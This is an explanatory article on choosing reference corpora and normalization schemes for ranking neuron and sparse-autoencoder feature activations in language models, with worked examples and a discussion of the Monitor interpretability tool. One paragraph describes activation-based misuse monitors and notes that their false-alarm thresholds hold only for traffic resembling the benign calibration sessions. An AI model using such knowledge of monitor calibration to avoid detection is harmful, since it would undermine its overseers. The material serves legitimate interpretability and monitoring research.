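# Choosing the reference distribution for normalizing neuron and feature activations

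## What does it mean to call a neuron or feature highly active?

Much interpretability research on language models studies individual neurons or features, each of which produces one number for every piece of text the model processes. Researchers collect the passages that produce the largest numbers, describe what those passages have in common, and use the description to explain the model's behavior or to watch for misuse. This work depends on deciding which numbers are large. Researchers can judge that only by comparing a number with those the same neuron or feature produces on other text, and a different choice of text can give a different answer.

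A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It represents each token as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer of the model adds to that vector, and the final result gives a prediction of the next token. A unit is anything inside the model that yields one value per token, and that value is the unit's activation. The units researchers describe most often are neurons and the features of sparse autoencoders. On November 9, 2026, Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing units, announced on its blog *The Residual Stream* pages for 8.6 million neurons from nine models. Nobody can judge that many units by eye, so software has to apply a rule for which activations count as high.

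### Neurons and their signs

A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a learned weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example with inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. The function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the activation is 0.666. On the same input, the other two neurons in the layer have activations of 1.57 and 0.

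With ReLU, zero is the bottom of the scale. Many current language models, including the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families, use gated neurons instead, and for these zero is somewhere in the middle. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, set out the calculation. A gated neuron has two sets of input weights, *g* (the gate) and *u*, and its activation on a token vector *x* is

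a(x) = Swish(g · x) × (u · x).

Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU. It passes large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. The second factor can have either sign, so the product can be strongly positive or negative. The neuron then adds its activation times an output vector *w* to the token's vector. A large negative activation therefore subtracts *w*, which changes the token's vector as much as adding it would.

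Negative activations can be common. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) ran OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens of general training text and examined one neuron in its last layer. They had expected mostly positive activations based on the neuron's weights, but on 67.7% of tokens the gate was positive and the other factor was negative, which makes the activation negative.

A neuron's strongest positive and negative activations can also occur on different content. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang et al., 2024) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose most negative activations occur on text about Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest, while its most positive ones occur on phrases such as "east coast" and "eastern sierra". *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) shows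 a neuron from a small OpenAI model of Python code whose top negative activations are on the function name *sorted* and whose top positive ones are on the keyword *for*. For such neurons, "highly active" has to include both large positive and large negative activations.

### Features of a sparse autoencoder

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to describe. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, separately trained network that offers other units to look at. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on vectors from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The SAE rewrites each vector *x* as a fixed offset plus a weighted sum,

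x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … ,

where each *d* is a learned direction and each *f* is the activation of one feature. The encoder that computes the *f* values ends in a ReLU, so in this design they are never negative. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalizes activity, with the result that most features are at zero most of the time. The largest of the three dictionaries had about 34 million features, and on an average token fewer than 300 were active. One of them responds most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and more weakly to other San Francisco landmarks.

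A feature's activation density is the share of tokens on which it is active at all, and densities vary widely. Neuronpedia lists one feature with a density of 0.007%, measured on 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each. The feature is active on roughly 220 of those 3.1 million tokens, so any activation above zero is already unusual for it. Another feature on Neuronpedia, from an SAE with the same number of features, has a density of 1.277%, which would be about 40,000 tokens in a sample of that size.

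### Why raw values do not compare

Ranking a neuron at 8 as more active than a neuron at 2 means little, because a neuron's activation can be rescaled without changing what the model computes. Take a gated neuron, multiply its weights *u* by 10 and divide its output vector *w* by 10. The activation is now ten times as large on every token, but the neuron still adds (10a)(w/10) = aw to the token's vector, so the model's predictions do not change. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, state this for a whole layer at once, with a separate factor for each neuron, and *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) gives the version for a single neuron. Neither work is about interpretability. Li and Shen want to average the weights of two models, and changes like this one make networks that compute similar things look more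 different than they are.

The factor can also be negative. If it is −1 instead of 10, every activation changes sign and the model still behaves identically, so whether the east coast is the positive or negative side of a neuron is a convention. For ReLU neurons, the factor must be positive to keep the model's behavior the same.

SAE features have the same problem. Templeton and colleagues point out that an SAE could make a feature's activations small and its direction *d* long without changing the reconstruction. They therefore multiply each activation by the length of *d* and treat the product as the activation. This product is the length of the vector the feature contributes, but we can't tell from it whether a contribution of that length is routine for the feature or happens once in a million tokens.

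The algebra proves only that a model's behavior does not fix the scale of its neurons. In practice, training also gives different units different scales. For neurons, *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) reports that patterns of variance "differ strikingly across the layers", enough to distort methods that compare neurons by the weights a classifier assigns to them.

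The clearest example for SAE features is *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024), which counts a feature as active when it reaches 20% of its own maximum activation. The paper examines which features in neighboring layers of GPT-2-small tend to fire on the same tokens, so it needed one rule for 24,576 features in each of 12 layers. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues recorded each feature's maximum over 17.5 million tokens and found that the maxima "vary widely". They reasoned that one feature might never reach a constant cutoff while another almost always would. ("Almost always" presumably means nearly every time the feature is active, since SAE features are zero on most tokens.)

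Average activations are just as uneven as maximum activations. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) totals feature activation in each of many SAEs and reports that in the median SAE, 3.3% of the features account for half of the total and 26.6% account for nine tenths. These totals depend on both how often and how strongly a feature fires, so they cannot show which causes the imbalance. Either way, lists of the largest raw activations on different prompts are likely to repeat the same small group of units.

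### The reference distribution

The remedy is to compare each unit's activation with that same unit's activations on other inputs. Sajjad and colleagues describe a neuron as the vector of its activation values over a dataset, one value per word. The dataset is the reference corpus, and those values form the unit's reference distribution.

The cumulative distribution F(v) is the share of tokens in the reference corpus on which the unit's activation is at or below v. The p-quantile is the smallest recorded activation v for which F(v) is at least p. For example, the unit's activation exceeds its 0.9 quantile on at most a tenth of the tokens.

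The example below uses invented figures for two units on ten tokens. Unit A responds to words about food, and unit B responds to something common in all prose.

| Unit and reference text | Ten activations, sorted | F(1.2) | 0.9 quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A, news | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Unit B, news | 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 12 | 0.2 | 8 |
| Unit A, recipes | 0, 0, 0.3, 0.8, 1.1, 1.4, 1.6, 1.9, 2.3, 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

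Suppose both units output 1.2 on a new token. Compared with their activations on the news text, this value is high for A, above nine of its ten recorded activations, and low for B. A token is an exceedance for a unit if the unit's activation on it is above a chosen threshold. If the threshold is the 0.9 quantile, the new token is an exceedance for A but not for B. If recipes replace the news as the reference text, A's 1.2 falls in the middle of the range, even though the model and the new token are the same.

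A claim that a unit is "highly active" on a token is incomplete unless it specifies a reference corpus and a degree of rarity. In practice, the activations that count as high are much rarer than one in ten. Feucht and Bau describe work on image models that looked only at the regions where a unit exceeded its top 1% level. For a language model, the threshold may be a value the unit exceeds on only 1 token in 100,000, and ten thousand tokens are too few to estimate such a value reliably. A gated neuron needs two thresholds, one for unusually positive activations and one for unusually negative ones.

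A quantile measures only how rare an activation is. The unit's effect on the model's output depends on both the activation and the unit's output vector, so a unit can be far into the tail of its distribution and still contribute very little.

### Where reference text enters

Text from outside the prompt under study comes in at several stages of a project. The earliest is SAE training, which is easy to overlook because it happens before anyone measures a distribution. An SAE learns its dictionary from a body of text, and that text affects which features exist to be measured. Neurons have no such extra step, but they are learned from the model's own training text, which outsiders often cannot get. The LessWrong post *exploring llama 3 8b mlp neurons* used a 10-billion-token sample of FineWeb-Edu, a public set of educational web pages, because Meta had not released Llama 3's training data.

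The next use of text is to find exemplars, the excerpts from which a person or a language model writes a unit's description. Templeton and colleagues show excerpts from the 20 inputs in their SAE dataset that activated a feature most. Choi and colleagues, who described all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, combined a million chatbot conversations with 10 billion tokens of web text because the model had learned from web pages before becoming a chat assistant. They also put the model's standard chat opening in front of each web excerpt, so that the model would process it as a user's message. If a unit's subject never comes up in the chosen text, the unit will still have a top 20, but those excerpts won't be informative. Lin and colleagues describe a similar problem with a Python model. Ordinary code files contain comments and variable names with words that weren't part of that model's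 training, and the top activations on these files made no sense until the team simplified them.

Reference text also sets the scale for a unit's current value. Balcells and colleagues divide an activation by the feature's maximum over 17.5 million tokens, so whether the feature counts as active on a new prompt depends on those tokens. Other formulas use a mean, a standard deviation or a quantile, but these are also computed from some corpus.

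A monitor that watches a model in use needs a threshold for raising an alarm, usually chosen by deciding how many false alarms on harmless text are tolerable. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, set theirs to flag at most 5% of a set of benign recorded sessions. Their monitor is a small classifier that combines many activations into one score. As with a single unit, the threshold is a quantile of the scores on the benign sessions, so the 5% limit is guaranteed only for traffic that resembles those sessions.

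Projects can use different text at each stage, and many do. For one SAE trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Neuronpedia lists the training dataset as a version of the Pile, a large public text collection, and the dataset behind the feature pages as "Various". If a company then used its own customers' chats to set alarm thresholds for those features, each alert would depend on the text used to train the SAE, the text used to describe the feature, and the chats used to set the threshold.

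## How do the normalization schemes work, and where do they disagree?

A normalization scheme converts a unit's activation into a score that researchers can compare across units. The common schemes use different statistics of the reference distribution, such as its maximum, its standard deviation or an extreme percentile, so they can rank the same units differently on a given token.

The example below uses invented numbers for three units from one layer. It shows each unit's activation on one new token and its statistics from a reference corpus of 10 million tokens. The tail quantile is the value a unit exceeds on 1 token in 100,000. Unit C's maximum comes from a single corrupted document.

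| Unit | New activation | Maximum | Tail quantile | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 40 | 30 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| C | 6 | 60 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 |

Three units have six possible orders, and four schemes produce four of them.

| Scheme | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw value | 12 | 3 | 6 | A, C, B |
| Divided by maximum | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.10 | B, A, C |
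| Divided by tail quantile | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.5 | C, B, A |
| Z-score | 2.5 | 29.8 | 5.5 | B, C, A |

### Raw values and layer-wide constants

Ranking by raw value needs no reference corpus and makes sense when all units share a scale. Here it puts A first because A's activations are generally large. A's activation of 12 is well below its tail quantile of 30, while B and C are both above theirs.

Some SAEs apply a raw ranking internally, keeping only the *k* largest encoder outputs on each token and setting the rest to zero. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that a small feature that follows the same pattern as a large one may never fire, because both peak on the same tokens and the small one never outranks the large one. In the model Evo1, features that fired had a median variance 2.9 times that of features that never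 did.

Dividing every activation in a layer by one positive constant, such as the average length of the layer's vectors, doesn't change the order of units within the layer. Neither does subtracting the same number from every unit. Such constants are useful only for comparing layers or models, whose scales can differ widely. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured mean vector lengths of about 1,577 in a layer of Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in a layer of Gemma-2-2B and 35 in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

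In the same work, "z-score" refers to scaling by layer-wide constants. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen looked for SAE features that are more active in one group of model replies than in others. For each comparison, they computed one difference per feature, subtracted the mean of all the differences, and divided by the standard deviation *across features*. Every feature gets the same two constants, so the order within a comparison doesn't change. The step has an effect only because they then average two comparisons, and it keeps the one with larger numbers from dominating. The z-score in the table above uses a separate mean and standard deviation for each unit, measured across tokens, so it can reorder units.

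### Division by the maximum

If *M* is the unit's largest activation in the reference corpus, the score is

a / M.

Dividing by the maximum gives a score between 0 and 1 on the reference corpus for a unit that is never negative, and it requires storing only one number per unit. B moves from last to first because 3 is close to its largest activation. C drops to last because its maximum comes from the corrupted document. If C's next largest activation were 7, removing that document would raise C's score from 0.10 to 0.86 and put it first.

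The best-known use of this scheme is OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), in which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 describe neurons from text excerpts and their activations. To make the activations readable as text, they scaled them from 0 to 10. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) follows the same practice and states the rule explicitly. Negative activations become 0, the neuron's maximum becomes 10, and everything else becomes a discrete value in between. In an example from *Circuit Insights* (2025), the word "the" gets a 2 and "most" gets a 10. According to the same paper, the descriptions on Neuronpedia also originally came from this method.

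On this scale, a single outlier can hide the rest of a unit's activity. Unit C's activation is 4 or less on 99,999 of every 100,000 tokens, and an activation of 4 scales to 10 × 4/60, or 0.67, so all of those tokens get a 0 or a 1, depending on the rounding. A language model reading C's activations would see almost no activity outside the corrupted document. For a gated neuron, the scale also erases all negative activations, unless the researcher flips the sign and repeats the process.

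Other projects use the maximum to decide whether a unit is active. Balcells and colleagues set the cutoff at 20% of the maximum, which would be 8 for A, 0.8 for B and 12 for C. C would count as inactive at an activation of 6, even though it exceeds 6 on fewer than 1 token in 100,000. The cutoff also depends on the size of the corpus, because adding text can raise a maximum but never lower it. If Balcells and colleagues expanded their corpus from 17.5 million tokens to a billion, some features would have higher cutoffs and count as active less often.

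*BehaviorBox* (2025), which looks for kinds of words that one language model predicts better than another, limits this problem. It takes the 50 words that activate a feature most and keeps a word if its activation is above 25% of the maximum *or* if it ranks in the top 75% of the list. It therefore drops at most about a quarter of the words, however extreme the largest value is.

### Division by the mean positive activation

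This scheme averages only over the tokens on which the unit is active. With μ₊ for that average, the score is

a / μ₊.

A score of 1 means the unit's activation equals μ₊, its average when it fires. A few outliers have little influence on an average over many active tokens. The average over *all* tokens equals μ₊ times the unit's activation density, so we can convert between the two. If B averages 0.02 over all tokens and is active on 5% of them, its μ₊ is 0.02/0.05 = 0.4, and its activation of 3 is 7.5 times its average when active.

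The score doesn't reflect how often the unit fires. An activation of twice the usual strength scores 2 whether the feature fires on half of all tokens or one in a million. The scheme also suits gated neurons less well than SAE features. A gated neuron is rarely at exactly zero, and its many tiny positive activations pull μ₊ down, so moderate ones get high scores.

Antal, Csutora and colleagues (2026), in *TRAIL-UKB*, measured what this kind of rescaling changes. They trained a small transformer on the diagnosis histories of 502,383 participants in the UK Biobank, a British health database, with each diagnosis as one token. They trained SAEs on the transformer's activations and searched for simple rules that predict when a feature is active. One feature, for example, is active on reflux diagnoses in patients who also have gastritis or duodenitis.

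To choose among candidate rules, they used a weighted Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect prediction and about 0 for guessing. They weighted each active token in proportion to the feature's activation and each inactive token as 1, so the feature's scale affects the score. Suppose a rule correctly picks out 10 active tokens, misses 10 others, wrongly picks out 90 inactive ones, and correctly leaves out a very large number of inactive tokens. The rule scores about 0.22 if the feature's activations average 1, but about 0.51 if they average 10, because the false alarms then carry relatively less weight.

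Antal and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each activation by the feature's mean positive activation on the training data. They then re-ranked the stored candidate rules for 7,056 features. For 16.5% of the features, none of the previously top-scoring rules still ranked first. Most of these changes were small. The new best rule scored more than 0.01 above the old one for only 6.6% of features, and more than 0.05 above it for 1.5%.

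The correction mattered much more for comparing SAEs with cruder methods. In tests on held-out patients, the median score fell only from 0.725 to 0.699 for SAE features, but from 0.578 to 0.220 for a baseline built from random directions. The baseline scored 0.218 without any weighting by activation, so the scale of its activations explains nearly all of its apparent success.

Some rankings change little under normalization. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) compares attention scores, calculated from a model's weights, with and without a correction for each feature. Across 128 attention heads in Gemma-2-9B, the average rank correlation between the two versions ranged from about 0.88 to 0.985, depending on the layer. For the SAE features in *TRAIL-UKB*, the old and new rule scores had a rank correlation of 0.985, yet 9.5% of the scores changed by more than 0.10. Even when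 the correlation over thousands of features is high, there can be large changes among the top ten or fifty, which are usually the ones researchers look at.

### Z-scores

The z-score subtracts the unit's mean μ over all reference tokens and divides by its standard deviation σ:

z = (a − μ) / σ.

The z-score measures how many standard deviations the activation is from the unit's mean. Unit B ranks first with 29.8 because it is almost always near zero and its standard deviation is tiny. Unit A ranks last because it varies so much that an activation of 12 is only 2.5 standard deviations above its mean.

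In *Weak Labels Suffice to Read Out Event Response Patterns*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026) use z-scores of a multimodal model's gated neurons to detect events such as fights and accidents in video. They note that raw activations "vary widely in scale and sign" and divide by σ so that neurons with large scales don't dominate the later steps. Their reference distribution consists of clips from videos without the event. They center every video on the mean of these clips, including videos that contain the event. If they centered each group of clips on its own mean instead, the result would depend on how much of each video the event takes up.

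*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses each response as its own reference distribution. The mean and standard deviation come from that response's tokens, which removes differences in the general level of activation between responses. This works for finding where in a response a unit changes. However, a unit that is unusually active throughout the response has an average z-score of zero, just like a unit that is inactive throughout.

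We can work out how rare a value is from its z-score only if we know the shape of the distribution. Under a normal distribution, a z-score of 5.5 or more occurs about once in 50 million draws. But if C reaches 6 on 50 of the 10 million reference tokens, the true frequency is once in 200,000. A normal distribution can be a fair approximation for a combination of many neurons. Wei and colleagues combined their neurons into two scores and found that 89.6% of the event-free clips were within two standard deviations of the center, compared with the 86.5% expected for a two-dimensional normal distribution.

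For a single SAE feature it is a poor approximation, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose a feature is active on a share *p* of tokens, always with the same activation *v*, and is zero otherwise. Its mean is *pv* and its standard deviation is *v*√(p(1 − p)). Whenever it fires, its z-score is

(v − pv) / (v√(p(1 − p))) = √((1 − p)/p).

The strength *v* cancels out, so a feature that fires on 0.007% of tokens gets a z-score of about 120 whenever it fires, and one that fires on 1.277% gets about 8.8. These are the densities of the two Neuronpedia features mentioned earlier. Real features vary in strength, but ranking by z-score still strongly favors features that rarely fire, even when their current activation is ordinary for them.

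A related problem is that dividing by a very small standard deviation magnifies noise. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen ran into this when testing whether their differences between groups of replies could be due to chance. They shuffled the replies among the groups 200 times and recorded the largest difference each time. They used raw differences for this test because, after shuffling, the standard deviation is mostly noise and z-scoring makes the differences too large.

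Most implementations guard against division by zero. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* adds 0.00000001 to each standard deviation. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) excludes any feature whose scale on 1,000 reference prompts is below the same number. Safeguards this small do not help when a feature fired on only three reference tokens and its standard deviation is small but unreliable.

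*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* divides each activation by the unit's root mean square activation, √(μ² + σ²). It doesn't subtract the mean, so an activation of zero stays zero. For sparse features, the result is close to the z-score. Our three units would score 2.7, 29.4 and 5.4, which ranks them in the same order.

### Tail quantiles and percentile ranks

With *q* for the chosen tail quantile, the score is

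a / q.

Any score above 1 is an exceedance. In the example, C ranks first because its value of 6 is 50% above its quantile, while B is 20% above and A is far below. The corrupted document doesn't affect C's quantile if it contributes only a few tokens. In a corpus of 10 million tokens, a 1-in-100,000 quantile is the value with 100 tokens above it, and changing one of those from 5 to 60 doesn't move the quantile. However, estimating the quantile takes a lot of text because it depends on those few tokens at the top.

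Sparse features can break the scheme. If a feature is active on fewer than 1 in 100,000 tokens, its 1-in-100,000 quantile is zero, and we can't divide by it. A similar problem occurs at less extreme quantiles. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines a common way to turn activations into on/off values, by marking the top share α of inputs as "on". With α = 5%, this works for a neuron whose activations are all different. But for an SAE feature that is active on 1.277% of tokens, no threshold marks exactly 5%, because every positive threshold marks 1.277% or less and a threshold of zero marks everything.

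Scores above 1 are also hard to compare, because units differ in how far their activations extend beyond the quantile. The percentile rank avoids this by asking directly how rare the activation is. Let S(a) be the share of reference tokens on which the unit's activation is *a* or higher. The percentile rank is 1 − S(a), if we count only tokens below *a*. Since interesting values all crowd together just below 100%, it is easier to work with the negative logarithm,

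−log₁₀ S(a),

which is 3 for a value the unit reaches on 1 token in 1,000 and 5 for 1 in 100,000.

The first table doesn't include enough statistics to calculate this, so suppose that, out of 10 million tokens, A reaches 12 on 40,000 tokens, B reaches 3 on 20 tokens, and C reaches 6 on 50 tokens. The scores are then 2.4, 5.7 and 5.3, so B now ranks above C. C's activation is a larger multiple of its quantile than B's, but C reaches that activation on more tokens.

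The percentile rank doesn't change if we rescale the unit by a positive factor or apply any other transformation that keeps its values in order. Computing it requires storing the whole distribution or many quantiles for each unit. It also can't distinguish between activations above the largest one recorded. For these, S(a) is zero and the logarithm is infinite, so software has to cap the score. With 10 million reference tokens, the highest finite score is 7. C would get the same capped score for an activation of 61 as for one of 6,000.

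### Massive activations and special tokens

An extreme value that recurs throughout the reference corpus is a more serious problem than a rare accident like the corrupted document. In many language models, a few tokens have vectors ten to a hundred times as long as any other token's, and *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) excludes these tokens from its measurements of SAE quality for this reason. Researchers call such values massive activations. They often occur on the first token of a text, which later tokens attend to regardless of the text's content.

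Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show how much massive activations can distort a ranking of features. In the middle layers of ten models, massive activations caused a single direction to account for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the token vectors. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on each model from different random starting points, then ranked the features by importance, defined as the increase in the model's prediction error when they set the feature to zero.

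Each SAE represented the dominant direction with its own group of partly aligned features, 38 to 106 per model, or about 1% of the features that fire. In the most affected models, this group filled the top of the ranking. On average, 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no counterpart in an SAE trained from another starting point, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Across the whole ranking, however, more important features were slightly more likely to have a counterpart, so an overall correlation would not have revealed the problem.

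Delisle and Tan fixed this by excluding every feature whose direction had a squared cosine of at least 0.01 with the dominant direction. This removed between 0.72% and 3.92% of the features that fire, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 had a counterpart. They ranked features by damage to the model's predictions rather than by activation, so these figures don't carry over directly to lists of highly active units, but they show that a tiny group of features can dominate the top of a ranking.

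The first token causes problems for activation thresholds because it recurs. Researchers usually cut the reference corpus into short excerpts that all begin with the same special start marker. In these models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so each unit has the same activation on the start marker in every excerpt. Choi and colleagues used 95-token excerpts, so the start marker occurs about 105,000 times in 10 million tokens of such text.

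Suppose that unit C has an activation of 300 on the start marker. The top 100 tokens, which determine the 1-in-100,000 quantile, are then all start markers, so the quantile rises from 4 to 300 and C's score for an activation of 6 falls from 1.5 to 0.02. The 1-in-1,000 quantile would also be 300. Collecting more text wouldn't help, because each new excerpt adds another start marker. Z-scores wouldn't help either, because C's standard deviation rises to about 31 and the z-score for the same activation falls from 5.5 to less than 0.1. In the excerpts from Choi and colleagues, the start marker is only the first of 30 tokens in the fixed chat opening, and any of them could set the quantile.

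Excluding special tokens from the reference distribution brings C's quantile back to 4. Special tokens in new prompts then have to be excluded too. Otherwise, C would score a false alarm of 300/4 = 75 on the first token of every prompt. Excluding special tokens also hides units that respond to them for a reason. Choi and colleagues found 109 neurons with at least one candidate description that mentions a special token.

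Excluding the first token is enough for some models. Delisle and Tan report that it reduces the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but leaves it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. For models like Qwen, filtering by vector length is safer than using a list of token positions. In Delisle and Tan's test of a published set of Qwen SAEs, cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length each removed about 0.8% of the vectors in the early and middle layers they examined, so the exact cutoff hardly mattered there.

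Vector length can also affect activations on less extreme tokens. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) describes SAE features that respond mainly to the length of a token's vector instead of its content. Of their nonzero activations, 86% were on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors, and when they fired on those tokens, their average activation was 48 times the average over all tokens. Dividing by the unit's own maximum or quantile can't correct this because it rescales all of the unit's activations equally, so the same tokens remain at the top and supply the same exemplars. Dividing each token's activations by the length of its vector can change the order of tokens for a unit, though it keeps the order of units on each token. Antal and colleagues do something similar in *TRAIL-UKB* by rescaling every vector to the same length before it enters the SAE.

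### Two signs and four sign combinations

Gated neurons can have large positive or negative activations, so a scheme for them should map zero to zero. *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (2022) divides each unit's activations by their largest *absolute* value, which gives scores between −1 and 1 and preserves both zero and sign. Z-scores don't guarantee this. If unit A were a gated neuron with an activation of 0, it would add nothing to the token's vector, but its z-score would be (0 − 2)/4 = −0.5.

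Dividing positive and negative activations by the same number can still leave the largest activation on one side with a score well below 1 in magnitude. The OLMo-7B neuron that Gerstner and Schütze examined in *GLUScope* ranges from −5.12 to 3.48, so dividing by 5.12 gives its most positive activation a score of 0.68. Using a separate maximum or tail quantile for each side avoids this. Choi and colleagues keep separate exemplars for positive and negative activations.

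Wei and colleagues check only one tail. They flip the sign of any neuron whose mean is lower in videos with the event than in the reference clips, so an unusually high score always points toward the event. This requires labeled examples of the event. Without them, someone looking for unusual activity of any kind has to check both tails.

Splitting activations into a positive and a negative tail may not be enough. In the product Swish(g · x) × (u · x), the gate input g · x and the other factor u · x can each be positive or negative, which makes four combinations. The activation is positive when both are positive or both are negative, but its size differs greatly between these two cases. Swish never goes below about −0.28, so a negative gate input limits the activation to about 0.28 times the size of the other factor, while a positive gate input sets no such limit.

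The OLMo neuron's output vector makes "again" more likely as the next token. Its largest positive activations occur when both inputs are positive, and Gerstner and Schütze found no clear pattern in them. But when both inputs are negative, which happens on 17.34% of tokens, the strongest activations are on tokens that "again" could plausibly follow, such as "once". None of these is above 1.58, so they would not appear in a list of the neuron's highest activations, nor would they count as exceedances if the threshold for positive activations were 2.

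*GLUScope* treats each combination as a separate distribution. Gerstner and Schütze recorded how often each one occurs, its average activation and its 16 most extreme examples. Collecting this took about five days on a single GPU. The published figures are enough to divide by a mean or a maximum within each combination, but tail quantiles would require another run over the text.

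## How does a tool decide which units to show and explain?

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 458,752 neurons, so a 50-token prompt produces about 23 million activations. Nobody can read more than a few dozen descriptions at a time, so any tool for looking inside the model has to discard nearly all of these activations. Normalization is only one of the steps that determine which units are left.

### Monitor, from prompt to screen

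Transluce (2024), an independent research lab, built Monitor, an interface for observing and steering a language model's internal computations. It came out in October 2024 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and uses the neuron descriptions that Choi and colleagues published at the same time.

When a user enters a prompt, Monitor divides each neuron's activation by the neuron's 1 − 10⁻⁵ quantile, a value the neuron exceeds in only 1 of 100,000 reference cases. It ranks the neurons by this score and looks up the descriptions of those at the top. A classifier judges from each description whether the neuron is relevant and removes the others. Monitor then sorts the remaining neurons into clusters. (It can also rank neurons by attribution, an estimate of their effect on the model's output.)

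Here is an invented example. A user asks for help with a cake recipe, and three neurons respond:

| Description | Activation | Tail quantile | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commas in lists | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | Ranks high, but the classifier removes it |
| Oven temperatures | 2 | 2.5 | 0.8 | Appears on the screen |
| Cooking verbs | 5 | 20 | 0.25 | Ranks too low to reach the classifier |

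The user never sees the neuron for cooking verbs, even though it has the largest raw activation and a relevant description. The user also never sees the neuron for commas, which is the most unusual of the three by Monitor's own measure.

The tool ranks neurons by their activations, but its classifier relies on their descriptions, so a poor description can hide a highly active neuron. To limit this problem, Choi and colleagues generated 25 descriptions per neuron and kept the best one. They produced the descriptions by showing a language model 10 to 20 of the excerpts that activate the neuron most, with the most active tokens highlighted. A second model then used each description to predict the neuron's activations on 25 other excerpts, 20 with high activations and 5 chosen at random. They scored each description by the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

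Candidate descriptions of the same neuron can differ greatly. For one neuron in the last layer, the best description lists word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" and scores 0.86. Another mentions technical information and official documentation and scores 0.01. If the second description had gone into the database, Monitor's classifier might have kept the neuron for questions about paperwork and removed it for questions about spelling.

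On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average, and a human expert's scored 0.55. The project cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron, which made it affordable to describe every neuron in Monitor twice, once for positive and once for negative activations. A description may not fit the activation at hand, though, because it is based on the neuron's strongest activations. Choi and colleagues note that neurons with a large effect on an output often have activations below that range.

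### What the reference corpus contains

The million conversations in the reference corpus come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the 10 billion tokens of web text come from FineWeb. Choi and colleagues kept only the first 95 tokens of each conversation, including the 30-token chat opening. They cut the web pages into 65-token stretches and placed each one after the same opening.

Each conversation therefore contributes at most 65 tokens after the opening, often just the user's first request and perhaps the start of a reply. The corpus contains little text from late in long conversations. The opening is identical every time, including the date, July 26, 2024.

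The published descriptions of the corpus leave open two points that affect the scores. The first is the ratio of chat to web text. Choi and colleagues divided the corpus into three equal parts that "contain equal numbers of Fineweb and LMSYS sequences". This could mean that each part is half chat and half web. But 10 billion tokens are enough for about 154 million web excerpts, so an even mixture with a million conversations would use less than 1% of them. The phrase could also mean that each part has the same number of web excerpts as the other parts, and the same number of chat sequences. In that case, if they used all the web text, chat would make up only about 0.65% of the corpus.

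Suppose a neuron activates on 1 in 1,000 chat tokens, in response to a phrase typical of chatbot users, and never activates on web text. In an even mixture of chat and web text, it is active on 1 token in 2,000, so only the top 2% of its activations exceed the 1 − 10⁻⁵ quantile. In the mixture with 0.65% chat, it is active on about 1 token in 155,000, so that quantile is zero and any activation looks extreme. Monitor's users write chat prompts, so they would see such neurons far more often with the second mixture.

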